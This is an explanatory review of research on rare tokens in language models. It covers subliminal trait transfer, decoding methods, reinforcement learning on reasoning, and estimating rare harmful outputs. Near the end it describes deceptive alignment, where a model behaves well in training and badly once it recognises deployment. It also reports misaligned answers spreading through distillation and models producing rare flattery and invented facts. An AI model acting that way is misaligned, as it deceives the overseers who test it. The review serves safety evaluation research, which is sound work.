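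Feng and colleagues argue that limiting how freely a student can change makes transfer stronger. With penalties on large weight changes, a rank-256 student showed about as much transfer as a rank-8 student, or more. They suggest that a student can fit the data more easily by adopting a simple preference than by memorising thousands of sequences. But in Liu and colleagues' experiment, penalising the student's KL divergence from the original model weakened transfer. Misaligned answers fell from 29.6% to 3.6%, although accuracy on the number task also fell by 12 percentage points. This penalty restricts the student's outputs, whereas Feng and colleagues restricted its weights and tuned their penalties to find the most transfer.

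### Rare tokens, small shifts or a few positions

For students trained on number sequences, the evidence points to small shifts in probability among ordinary tokens, with most of the signal at a minority of positions. Rare tokens can add to the signal, as the experiment with GPT-4.1 nano suggests, but they are not always needed. Nief and colleagues varied the temperature at which the teacher generated its numbers. A preference for cats transferred best under greedy decoding, where the teacher always chooses its most likely token and the tail is excluded. A preference for eagles transferred better at higher temperatures. They suggest the difference depends on how concentrated the teacher's probabilities are at the divergence tokens. Greedy decoding always shows a bias that changes the most likely digit, but sampling is needed to reveal one that only shifts probability between several digits.

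Small shifts in token probabilities are enough to pass on a trait because the student sees many tokens. Suppose a bias raises the probability of one number from 5% to 5.5%. A single draw provides about 0.0004 bits of evidence for the bias on average, but 30,000 independent draws provide 11 bits, enough to single out one bias among about 2,000.

Models differ in whether these shifts depend on context. Tang and colleagues measured how often biased teachers wrote each number, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. In Pythia models, these sequences kept 40–92% of the transfer, so much of the signal was in how often each number appeared. In OLMo models, they kept only 5–36%. Earlier studies had shuffled the teacher's numbers across all its responses, which also preserves their frequencies, and found that this sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen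 and Gemma. In those larger models, the signal must depend mostly on which number appears in which context.

Unlikely tokens matter more directly when the student trains on the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. Tang and colleagues had students continue ordinary documents, removed any text that mentioned the target animal, a bear, and trained the students to match a bear-loving teacher's probabilities. Those probabilities still included a value for "bear" at every position. The preference transferred most strongly when the loss covered only the teacher's top 5 to 30 tokens, so transfer didn't require the least likely tokens. As the previous section explained, this version of top-k distillation also inflates the probability of every token it keeps, which may have exaggerated the preference whenever an animal name was among them. Removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced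 transfer, though some remained when teacher and student were the same model.

A new trait can also appear in the student's low-probability tokens before it affects what the student writes. Feng tracked a student during full fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats. The probability of "cat" as the favourite animal rose smoothly from the start, but the student almost never gave that answer in the first thousand steps. The test used Qwen's default settings, a top-p of 0.8 and a top-k of 20, which probably excluded "cat" from sampling until its probability was high enough.

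## Removing or protecting rare tokens in sampling and reinforcement learning

Researchers can also test the value of unlikely tokens directly, by changing which tokens a decoder may pick or which ones count in training and seeing whether the model's answers improve. Most of these experiments use math problems because a program can check the answers.

### Starting from a less likely first token

In 2024, many language models answered mathematics questions immediately unless the prompt told them to work step by step. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, found that such models could often reason without that prompt if they started from a different token. Their method, chain-of-thought decoding, has three steps:

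1. Take the model's ten most likely first tokens, instead of only the likeliest.
2. Continue from each with greedy decoding, which gives ten responses.
3. Choose the response with the most confident answer. Confidence is the gap between the probabilities of the top two tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer.

One test question asks for the price of 16 glasses when a glass costs $5 and every second one costs 60% of that. Google's PaLM-2 Large answered "$60.00" with greedy decoding, at a confidence of 0.03. When its response began with the tenth most likely token instead, it worked through the calculation and reached the right answer, $64, at a confidence of 0.99.

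On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the method raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy from 34.8% to 63.2%, close to the 67.8% of a version trained to follow instructions. Mistral 7B improved from 9.9% to 25.1%. Extra attempts alone helped much less, with a majority vote over ten sampled responses reaching 40.6% for PaLM-2 Large and 12.9% for Mistral 7B.

Accuracy depended heavily on how the answer was chosen from the ten responses. On the first 100 problems, picking the response with the highest overall probability got 37% right, compared with 72% for picking by confidence and 44% for greedy decoding.

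Ordinary sampling did not have the same effect. With top-k at 10, Mistral 7B had the same ten first tokens available but scored 4.9%, half its greedy score. According to Wang and Zhou, sampling usually produces a direct answer because the model assigns high probability to first tokens that lead to one. Sampling also draws every later token at random, and a single wrong digit can spoil a calculation.

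One less likely choice followed by likely ones can therefore lead to a better answer. Every starting token was in the top ten, so this is not evidence about very unlikely tokens. The method is now mainly of historical interest because developers train models to reason before they answer.

### The dispute over min-p

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed min-p sampling to keep text coherent at high temperatures. Min-p removes tokens whose probability falls below a set fraction of the most likely token's probability. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence about rainbows breaks off after "dispersion of", and the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. A temperature of 3 lowers this to 34.4% and raises "water" from 0.1% to 3.4%. At that temperature, top-p keeps "water", but min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

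They compared the two methods on GSM8K and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These are Mistral 7B's scores:

| Temperature | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.0% | 29.2% | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| 1.0 | 25.0% | 25.9% | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 24.8% | 28.1% | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| 2.0 | 6.5% | 26.3% | 0% | 6.2% |
| 3.0 | 0.5% | 24.6% | 0% | 0% |

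Min-p scores far higher at high temperatures, but both methods do best at a temperature of 0.7, where they are about equal. The GPQA scores are also less impressive than they look, because guessing among the four options would score 25%, and at a temperature of 2 or 3 min-p mostly kept the model coherent enough to guess.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence and concluded that min-p does not improve quality, diversity or the trade-off between them. The original study of human ratings had left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the total. Schaeffer and colleagues restored these scores and ran 12 tests of whether people rated min-p higher than another sampler. Five were significant at the 5% level, but after a correction for the number of tests only one was, a comparison with plain sampling at a temperature of 3.

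Nguyen and colleagues responded with a new human study. Min-p again scored highest in some conditions, but in all of them it scored lower than it did at a more moderate temperature.

Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a large test on GSM8K, with nine model sizes from four families, in base and instruction-tuned versions, and 31 temperatures. They compared each sampler's best score after an equal number of tries, since a method can come out ahead simply because its developers tried more settings. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from top-k, top-p and plain sampling. With a different prompt format, it came out ahead for 2 of 12 models.

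Min-p thus limits the damage from a high temperature, but there is little evidence that it produces better text than other samplers at their best settings. At moderate temperatures, the exact rule for removing low-probability tokens seems to matter little.

### Enumerating distinct paths

Self-consistency, a common way to improve accuracy, samples several responses and takes a majority vote on the answer. Many of the samples repeat each other. If A has a probability of 88% and B 12% after truncation, as in the five-token example of the first section, about seven of eight samples will begin with A.

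Li and colleagues avoid the repetition with distinct leaf enumeration, which treats the possible responses as a branching tree. The program first generates one response with greedy decoding and records every position where truncation left more than one token. It then takes the unexplored alternative with the highest path probability and continues greedily from there to the end. The path probability is the product of the token probabilities from the start of the response up to that alternative. The program repeats this until it has enough responses, and stops a branch early if ten tokens in a row match those of an earlier branch.

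With eight responses from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, enumeration scored 44.4% on GSM8K, compared with 38.7% for sampling with the same top-p and top-k cutoffs. On a coding test, at least one of eight programs was right for 51.2% of the problems with enumeration and 45.7% with sampling. Tuning the sampling temperature to 0.6 raised the sampling scores to 41.3% on GSM8K and 48.2% on the coding test, which removes nearly half of enumeration's advantage.

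The improvement came from searching likely responses more thoroughly. Enumerated responses had higher probabilities than sampled ones and were more accurate on average. When the researchers lowered the cutoff to admit less likely tokens, sampling became less accurate and the accuracy of enumeration levelled off. As with chain-of-thought decoding, the useful alternatives were tokens ranked just below the top choice, which a greedy decoder ignores, and the program continued each one with the model's most likely tokens.

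### High-entropy positions in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), unlikely tokens matter differently, because the model learns only from responses it samples. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, the model writes a group of responses to each problem, often eight. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, and training makes the token more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A sensible "wait" in a wrong response therefore becomes less likely along with the mistake.

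Over many steps, this training usually narrows the model's distributions, and progress can stall because the model stops sampling different approaches. Researchers have tried to prevent this by focusing on either high-entropy positions or low-probability tokens. These are easy to confuse. Where two words are equally likely, the entropy is high although neither word is unlikely. In the five-token example, the entropy is fairly low, but C is a low-probability token whenever the model draws it.

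*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy at each position in about a million tokens of reasoning by Qwen3-8B. Half of the positions had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth were above 0.672 nats, roughly the entropy of a coin toss. Words such as "however", "suppose" and "since" had some of the highest average entropies, while word endings and parts of formulas had some of the lowest. Lowering the temperature only at high-entropy positions reduced accuracy much more than lowering it only at the others.

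The researchers then trained three base models with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. One version of the training used every token to update the model, and the other used only tokens at the 20% of positions with the highest entropy. The table gives accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, and average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, including both years of AIME.

| Base model | Tokens that count | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six |
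|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All | 33.3% | 25.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Top 20% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | All | 45.2% | 38.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | Top 20% | 50.4% | 42.9% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | All | 55.8% | 45.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Top 20% | 63.5% | 56.7% | 70.7% |

Leaving 80% of the tokens out of training did not harm the smallest model and improved the larger two. The gain grew with model size, though three models from one family are weak evidence for a trend. Training the 8B model only on the omitted 80% worked much worse than normal training. Wang and colleagues also saw a gain in Llama-3.1-8B, but consider it less convincing because that model did poorly on AIME under either method.

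In the 14B model, 87% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were the same before and after training.

### Protecting rare tokens with Lp-Reg

In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), Huang, Xu and colleagues propose that RLVR stalls because it eliminates what they call "reasoning sparks", words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "however" that can start a new line of reasoning even when the model gives them a low probability. After GRPO training, the model used these words mostly by rote, in places where it already gave them a high probability.

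The standard remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability more widely. In this study the bonus made training collapse sooner, because it also raised the probability of irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine". Within the low-probability range, the exploratory words had a higher average probability than the irrelevant ones throughout training, so a probability threshold can partly separate them.

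Their method, low-probability regularisation (Lp-Reg), uses such a threshold. Suppose that at some position the model gives "So" a probability of 40%, "Then" 30%, "Thus" 25% and "Wait" 1%, and spreads the other 4% thinly over thousands of tokens.

1. Noise threshold. Lp-Reg treats every token with less than 2% of the top token's probability as noise, which is the min-p rule. Here the threshold is 0.8%, so "Wait" survives.
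2. Proxy distribution. It sets the noise to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. "Wait" rises from 1% to 1.04%.
3. Conditions. It adds a penalty only if the token that the model drew meets three conditions. Its probability must be among the lowest 1% in the training batch (0.5% for the larger model), it must be above the noise threshold, and its advantage must be negative.
4. Penalty. The penalty is the KL divergence of the model's distribution from the proxy, D(proxy‖model). It grows without limit if the model's probability for a token in the proxy approaches zero while the proxy stays fixed.

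Huang and colleagues compared Lp-Reg with other methods on five mathematics benchmarks. In on-policy training, the model is updated once on each batch of responses before it generates the next batch, while in off-policy training it is updated eight times.

| Method | Qwen3-14B, off-policy | Qwen3-14B, on-policy | Qwen2.5-32B, off-policy | Qwen2.5-32B, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.1% | 57.4% | 47.3% | 48.6% |
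| GRPO with entropy bonus | – | 50.4% | – | 23.3% |
| Clip-Higher | 56.2% | – | 51.5% | – |
| Top 20% by entropy | 55.9% | 57.5% | 51.5% | 50.7% |
| Lp-Reg | 57.1% | 60.2% | 50.6% | 52.5% |

Lp-Reg's best result, 60.17%, is 2.66 points above the next best method for that model, and its lead for Qwen2.5-32B is about one point. Lp-Reg did not come first for either model in off-policy training. The table uses each method's best score during training, which tends to favour methods whose scores fluctuate.

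These figures come from about 1,000 training steps for the 14B model and 800 for the 32B model. In a separate run, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B with Lp-Reg for about 3,000 steps (81,204 GPU-hours) without a collapse. They did not train the other methods for as long, but several had already collapsed.

The comparison also partly tests the results for high-entropy positions. Training on the 20% of positions with the highest entropy was no better here than Clip-Higher, a core part of DAPO that loosens the limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability. One possible reason is that Huang and colleagues limited responses to 8,192 tokens. The limit was 20,480 in the earlier study, where training on forks made responses considerably longer.

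The two groups also disagree about which words appear at high-entropy positions. Huang and colleagues found mostly formatting and terms such as "sqrt" at the 1% of positions with the highest entropy, while "But", "Wait" and "Perhaps" were common among the least likely sampled tokens. But Huang and colleagues examined a base model at the start of training, whereas Wang and colleagues examined a finished reasoning model and ranked words by their average entropy. Huang and colleagues' penalty did not help when they applied it to the highest-entropy 1% of tokens instead of the least likely 1%.

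It is less clear why Lp-Reg works. In on-policy training, the proxy comes from the current model, so when "Wait" becomes less likely, its target probability falls too. The penalty equals −ln 0.96, or 0.04 nats, regardless of how the kept 96% of the probability is divided among tokens. In the example, it pushes the logit of "Wait" up by only 0.0004, while an advantage of −0.58 pushes it down by 0.57. The explanation fits off-policy training better, where the proxy stays fixed for eight updates.

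The researchers also report that training collapsed when they removed the noise filter. Without the filter, according to their formula, the on-policy proxy would match the model's distribution and the penalty would be zero, so their code may do more than the formula describes. The results are evidence that the method helps, but do not establish that it helps by protecting words like "wait".

### Large updates from unlikely tokens

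A few months earlier, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that RLVR pays too much attention to unlikely tokens. If the model draws token k with probability pₖ and advantage w, the gradient is

w(1 − pₖ) for the logit of k, and −w pⱼ for the logit of every other token j.

The probabilities of the other tokens sum to 1 − pₖ, so the size of the whole gradient is between about 1 and √2 times 1 − pₖ. The researchers prove similar bounds for the inner layers of the network.

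In the five-token example, drawing A gives A's logit a gradient of 0.13w, and drawing C gives C's logit a gradient of 0.99w, nearly eight times as much. But the model draws C much less often. After weighting by how often each token is drawn, A supplies 50% of the total, B 47%, and C, D and E together 4%. B, the runner-up, has a probability of only 12%, so it accounts for most of the disproportionate influence, and the tail accounts for very little.

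Yang and colleagues showed the effect in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learning logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers. Updating only on tokens with a probability below 25% changed the probabilities of the likely tokens more than updating on the likely tokens themselves. In normal training, tokens with a positive advantage should become more likely after a step, but slightly fewer than half of those with a probability above 75% did.

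The researchers tested two remedies. The first multiplies each token's advantage by αp + (1 − α), where p is the token's probability. With α at 0.3, the weight rises from 0.7 for the least likely tokens to 1 for those with a probability of 100%. The second, Lopti, updates first on tokens with a probability of up to 50% and then on the rest, so that the second update can correct side effects of the first. On the logic puzzles, the first method improved a 3-billion-parameter model's score by 35.9% relative to GRPO, Lopti by 38.5%, and the two together by 46.2%. On mathematics, the gains were much smaller, between 0.6 and 1.3 points on average, and combining the methods gave no further gain.

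These findings are mostly compatible with Lp-Reg, which defines "low probability" more narrowly. Lopti includes every token with a probability below 50%, whereas Lp-Reg includes only the least likely 1% of sampled tokens, excluding noise. The gradient formula also helps explain the loss of reasoning sparks, because a rare "wait" in a wrong response is pushed down almost as strongly as possible. Giving unlikely tokens less weight would weaken that push.

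When a rare token appears in a correct response, Yang and colleagues' method reinforces it less, while Lp-Reg leaves its reward unchanged. The difference is small for mathematics, where Yang and colleagues set α to 0.1, reducing the token's weight by at most 10%. Neither study tested the two methods together.

Yang and colleagues also found that ignoring high-probability tokens made GRPO much worse. This is consistent with the good results from training on high-entropy positions alone. At a high-entropy position, the model may well sample a token with a probability of 60%. Selecting positions by entropy keeps that token, while training only on unlikely tokens discards it. A model probably needs to learn from both the likely and the unlikely choices at these positions.

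### Whether RLVR only makes rare answers common

RLVR clearly makes models more accurate, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches them to solve new problems or only to produce more often the correct answers that the base model already gives occasionally. The main evidence is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. From n sampled responses to a problem, of which c are correct, the usual estimate is

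pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, its pass@1 for that problem is 1% but its pass@256 is 92%. A large k therefore shows which correct answers are rare and which are practically absent.

The dispute began with a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues. As Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, it found that base models catch up with their RLVR-trained versions when k is large. They observed the same in October 2026 with two Qwen3 models on 120 AIME problems:

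| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, after RLVR | 19.8% | 39.4% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 58.1% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, after RLVR | 28.3% | 50.1% | 60.6% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, hybrid | 27.2% | 51.7% | 64.2% | 72.5% |

RLVR nearly doubled the smaller model's pass@1, but the trained model's lead over the base model was gone by 256 attempts. Some of the problems the base model solved only after many attempts may have been lucky guesses, because the test checked only the final answer and the base model's answers were more varied than the trained model's. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would get 23% of the problems right at least once in 256 attempts.

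At each position, the hybrid compares the most likely next tokens of the base model and the trained model. If they differ, it uses the trained model's token, and otherwise it samples from the base model. The top tokens differed at only about 4% of positions, yet in the main run the hybrid achieved 90.5% of the improvement from RLVR (95% interval 77% to 109%). The trained model's tokens also change the text that follows, and hybrid responses were almost twice as long as the base model's.

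By definition, a borrowed token is not the base model's first choice, so the base model gives it a probability of at most 50%. Zhang and colleagues do not report how unlikely these tokens were. In a sample of successful responses to hard problems, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary wording changes, and only 2% were opening or pause words such as "Alright" and "Wait".

Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 13.2%, an effect that resembles chain-of-thought decoding. Forcing "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered pass@1 to 4.5%. A word that marks a useful change of direction can evidently do harm when a program inserts it in the wrong place, which limits what a method could achieve by making such words more common everywhere.

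At 256 attempts, the 4B hybrid's solve rate was 6.1 percentage points higher than the trained model's (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). Its lead over the base model was similar, but that interval included zero. RLVR's token choices can therefore be useful without the full loss of variety that usually comes with them. However, the comparison counts attempts rather than compute, and the hybrid has to run both models. Zhang and colleagues add that the result does not show that RLVR creates new lines of reasoning.

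Others argue that RLVR can produce solutions the base model lacked. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) cites studies in which RLVR improved pass@k substantially, and proposes that practice on simple subtasks lets a model build complex solutions. Suppose a problem takes 20 independent steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, so it solves the problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 12% of the time. The base model could in principle produce the correct answer, but no realistic number of samples would have found it. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether to call such an answer rare or new.

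The same example shows why ordinary RLVR works poorly on the hardest problems. If all eight responses in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. For a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, this happens in more than 99% of groups. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that, although standard RLVR often fails to extend what a model can solve at large k, a suitable sequence of training problems can. It tests whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model never solves in the same large number of attempts.

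## Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Researchers will usually find a correct answer that a model gives 1% of the time if they take 256 samples per problem. Harmful outputs can be far rarer than that and still matter, because people send language models billions of queries a day. If a model produces a certain harmful output once in 10,000 responses, a test with 500 samples has a 5% chance of finding it, but a million queries to the deployed model will produce about 100 cases.

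### What a small test can miss

If each response shows some behaviour with probability p, n independent responses show it np times on average, and the probability that at least one shows it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Estimating p with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100/p samples.

| Probability per response | Chance that 500 samples show it | Average cases in a million responses | Samples needed for a 10% error |
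|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.3% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.9% | 100 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.05% | 1 | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00005% | 0.001 | 100 billion |

A test that finds no harmful responses doesn't rule out that the model sometimes produces them. If 500 sampled responses are all harmless, the true rate of harmful responses could still be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence), or 6,000 in a million.

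*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 plainly harmful questions, without using tricks to get around refusals. The table gives the share of questions that drew at least one response that an automatic judge rated harmful.

| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
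| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The researchers sampled at a temperature of 1. A top-p cutoff would make some responses impossible and others more likely. This could raise or lower the rates, so a test has to use the sampling settings that users will get.

An average rate of 1 in 10,000 can also mean either that one query in 10,000 triggers the behaviour every time or that every query triggers it once in 10,000 responses. In the first case, a tester has to find that query, while in the second, repeating any query often enough will produce the behaviour. Researchers have developed separate methods for rarity over inputs and for rarity over the samples from one input.

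### Rarity over inputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how to estimate how often a given token would be a model's most likely next token across random inputs. The inputs were short sequences of independently drawn tokens, such as English words or hexadecimal characters. The models were transformers with only one, two or four layers, and they used greedy decoding, so all the randomness came from the input.

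The target tokens had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which Wu and Hilton measured by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs. (Even that gives only about four cases for the rarest tokens, so those reference values are rough.) Each estimation method could run the model just 65,536 times. They compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, one that makes the target token more likely, and then corrects for the change. One version adjusted the token probabilities at each position separately. Another changed one token at a time in a random walk, which let it find combinations of tokens that work together.
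- Activation extrapolation does not need any input that produces the target. The main version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), records the final hidden state for ordinary inputs and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 hidden states into 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

Suppose that a model outputs the target token only if both parts of the hidden state are unusual, and that each part is unusual for one input in 10,000. Among 65,536 inputs, about 6.6 have an unusual first part and 6.6 an unusual second part. QLD combines every first part with every second part, and about 43 of the resulting 4.3 billion combinations produce the target. This gives the correct estimate of 1 in 100 million, even though almost certainly none of the original inputs produced the target. The calculation assumes that the two parts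 are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent.

Importance sampling and QLD both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. Its position-by-position version did better on the smaller models, and its random-walk version did better on the larger ones.

That ranking depends partly on the scoring. For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton used the loss

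p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate, 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate, and infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid infinite losses, the researchers first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a loss that stays finite at zero and so needs no such adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned zero, while QLD tended to overestimate. This bias helped QLD do best under a loss that penalizes underestimates heavily. Under a roughly symmetric loss, the paper's new method, which moves sampled activations towards the target in stages, beat QLD on two of the three models and tied with it on the other. A tester whose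 main concern is missing a danger might therefore choose a different method from one who must also limit false alarms.

Importance sampling did better than extrapolation in Wu and Hilton's tests, but it has to find an example of the rare event, so they were more interested in extrapolation. They give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed to be impossible to reverse. Nobody can find an input that produces a particular code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random, which gives 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

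A similar problem could arise with deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training and badly once it recognises that it has been deployed. If testers cannot reproduce the cue that the model uses to recognise deployment, a method that needs an example of the bad behaviour will estimate its probability as zero.

Extrapolation might also offer a new way to make models safer, by letting developers train a model to lower its estimated probability of harm. With importance sampling, this training amounts to finding harmful cases and training on them, which developers already do. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the same organisation, the Alignment Research Center, shows that a method without sampling can beat sampling on wide networks with random weights. Trained language models have much more structure, so the result may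 not carry over to them.

### Reweighting responses from a modified model

Importance sampling also works for a single query, where the randomness comes from sampling the response. The tester draws k responses from a modified model that produces the rare output often, and estimates

P(harm) ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where p(xᵢ) is the probability of response xᵢ under the original model, q(xᵢ) is its probability under the modified one, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if not. The ratio p/q is the response's weight. Anyone who can run both models can calculate the weights from the token probabilities. The modified model must be able to produce every harmful response that the original can. Sampling from it with a top-p cutoff could break this condition.

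For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 times and the modified model does so half the time, with every harmful response 5,000 times as likely as before. Of 500 responses sampled from the modified model, about 250 are harmful, and each has a weight of 1/5,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000. The relative standard error is 4.5%. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million responses to achieve the same error.

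Angell and colleagues created the modified model by shifting the original's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, while keeping the two models similar enough for the importance weights to stay stable. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in response to harmless questions, and helped most when these were rare.

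The check on accuracy is weakest for the rarest outputs. The reference values came from 10,000 ordinary samples per query. If an output's true probability is 1 in 10,000, it appears once in that many samples on average, and 37% of the time it doesn't appear at all. One of the main comparisons left out queries where the output never appeared, so at this probability the remaining reference values would be 58% too high on average. Some estimates are much lower, such as 5 in a trillion for one question put to Phi-4, and nobody could check those by ordinary sampling.

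### How the weights can mislead

An importance-sampling estimate that is correct on average can still be wrong in nearly every test. Suppose there are two kinds of harmful response, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000 under the original model. The modified model produces the first kind half the time and the second only once in 100,000 responses. In 99.5% of tests with 500 samples, only the first kind appears, and the estimate is about 1 in 20,000, half the true total. In the other 0.5%, a response of the second kind appears with a weight of 5, which raises the estimate to about 1 in 100.

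Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. Relative to the square of the true probability, the variance of the estimate is

(1/k) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where r is how often the modified model produces the event. D is the chi-squared divergence, which is zero if the modification makes every version of the event more likely by the same factor and grows as the factors become more unequal. In the example with two kinds of response, r is 0.5 and D is about 12,500, so the bracket comes to about 25,000. For ordinary sampling it would be about 10,000. The modified model therefore gives a less precise estimate than the original would, even though half its responses are harmful.

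A tester would probably not notice this, because the usual diagnostic, effective sample size, falls when the observed weights are uneven. In 99.5% of tests, every harmful response has the same weight. Yang and colleagues warn that any amount of variance can go undetected in this way when some versions of the event never appear in the sample.

One method retrains the model until the event becomes common, with a penalty for moving away from the original next-token distributions. Its developers tested it on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using over 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion. In most tests, the event was that a particular token appeared anywhere in the response. For tokens with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. The estimates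 were still rough, and with 128 samples from GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16.

The researchers could check such small probabilities because the tails of the next-token distributions contain them. The probability that token v appears in a response equals the average, over ordinary responses, of

Σₗ p(v | text before position l),

where the sum covers the positions up to and including the first appearance of v. Every response contributes to this average, even if v never appears. For the rarest tokens in GPT-2, this calculation had a relative standard error of 0.74%. It doesn't extend easily to harmful advice, which no single token defines.

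### Forecasting from a small test to deployment

Even perfect estimates for the tested queries leave out the queries that users will send later. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how bad the worst of these will be. They call the probability that a query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly what to expect from the worst of n queries. Their forecast assumes that for large n

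−ln Q(n) ≈ A × n⁻ᵇ,

and fits A and b to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability Q above 1 in 9 million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 3,000. At these two thresholds, −ln Q is 16 and 8. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the highest elicitation probability should be about 2% among 10,000 queries and about 14% among 100,000.

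The researchers tested this method on queries that asked Claude models for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of just the highest.

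Most of these forecasts concern the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which the researchers calculated directly from token probabilities. This understates the risk, because a model can give the same advice in other words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query's probability of producing the keyword would exceed one half.

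Harm can be likely across many queries even if the worst single query is unlikely to cause it. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful response, at least one harmful response is almost certain. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk from 1,000 test queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as those in deployment. This assumption is doubtful for misuse, because users seeking harmful answers will change their queries when a model refuses. The experiments also covered deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the test, far short of billions of queries.

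### How much depends on the prompts

Slightly rewording a question can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful questions, without trying to make them better at eliciting harmful answers. For a question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst rewording.

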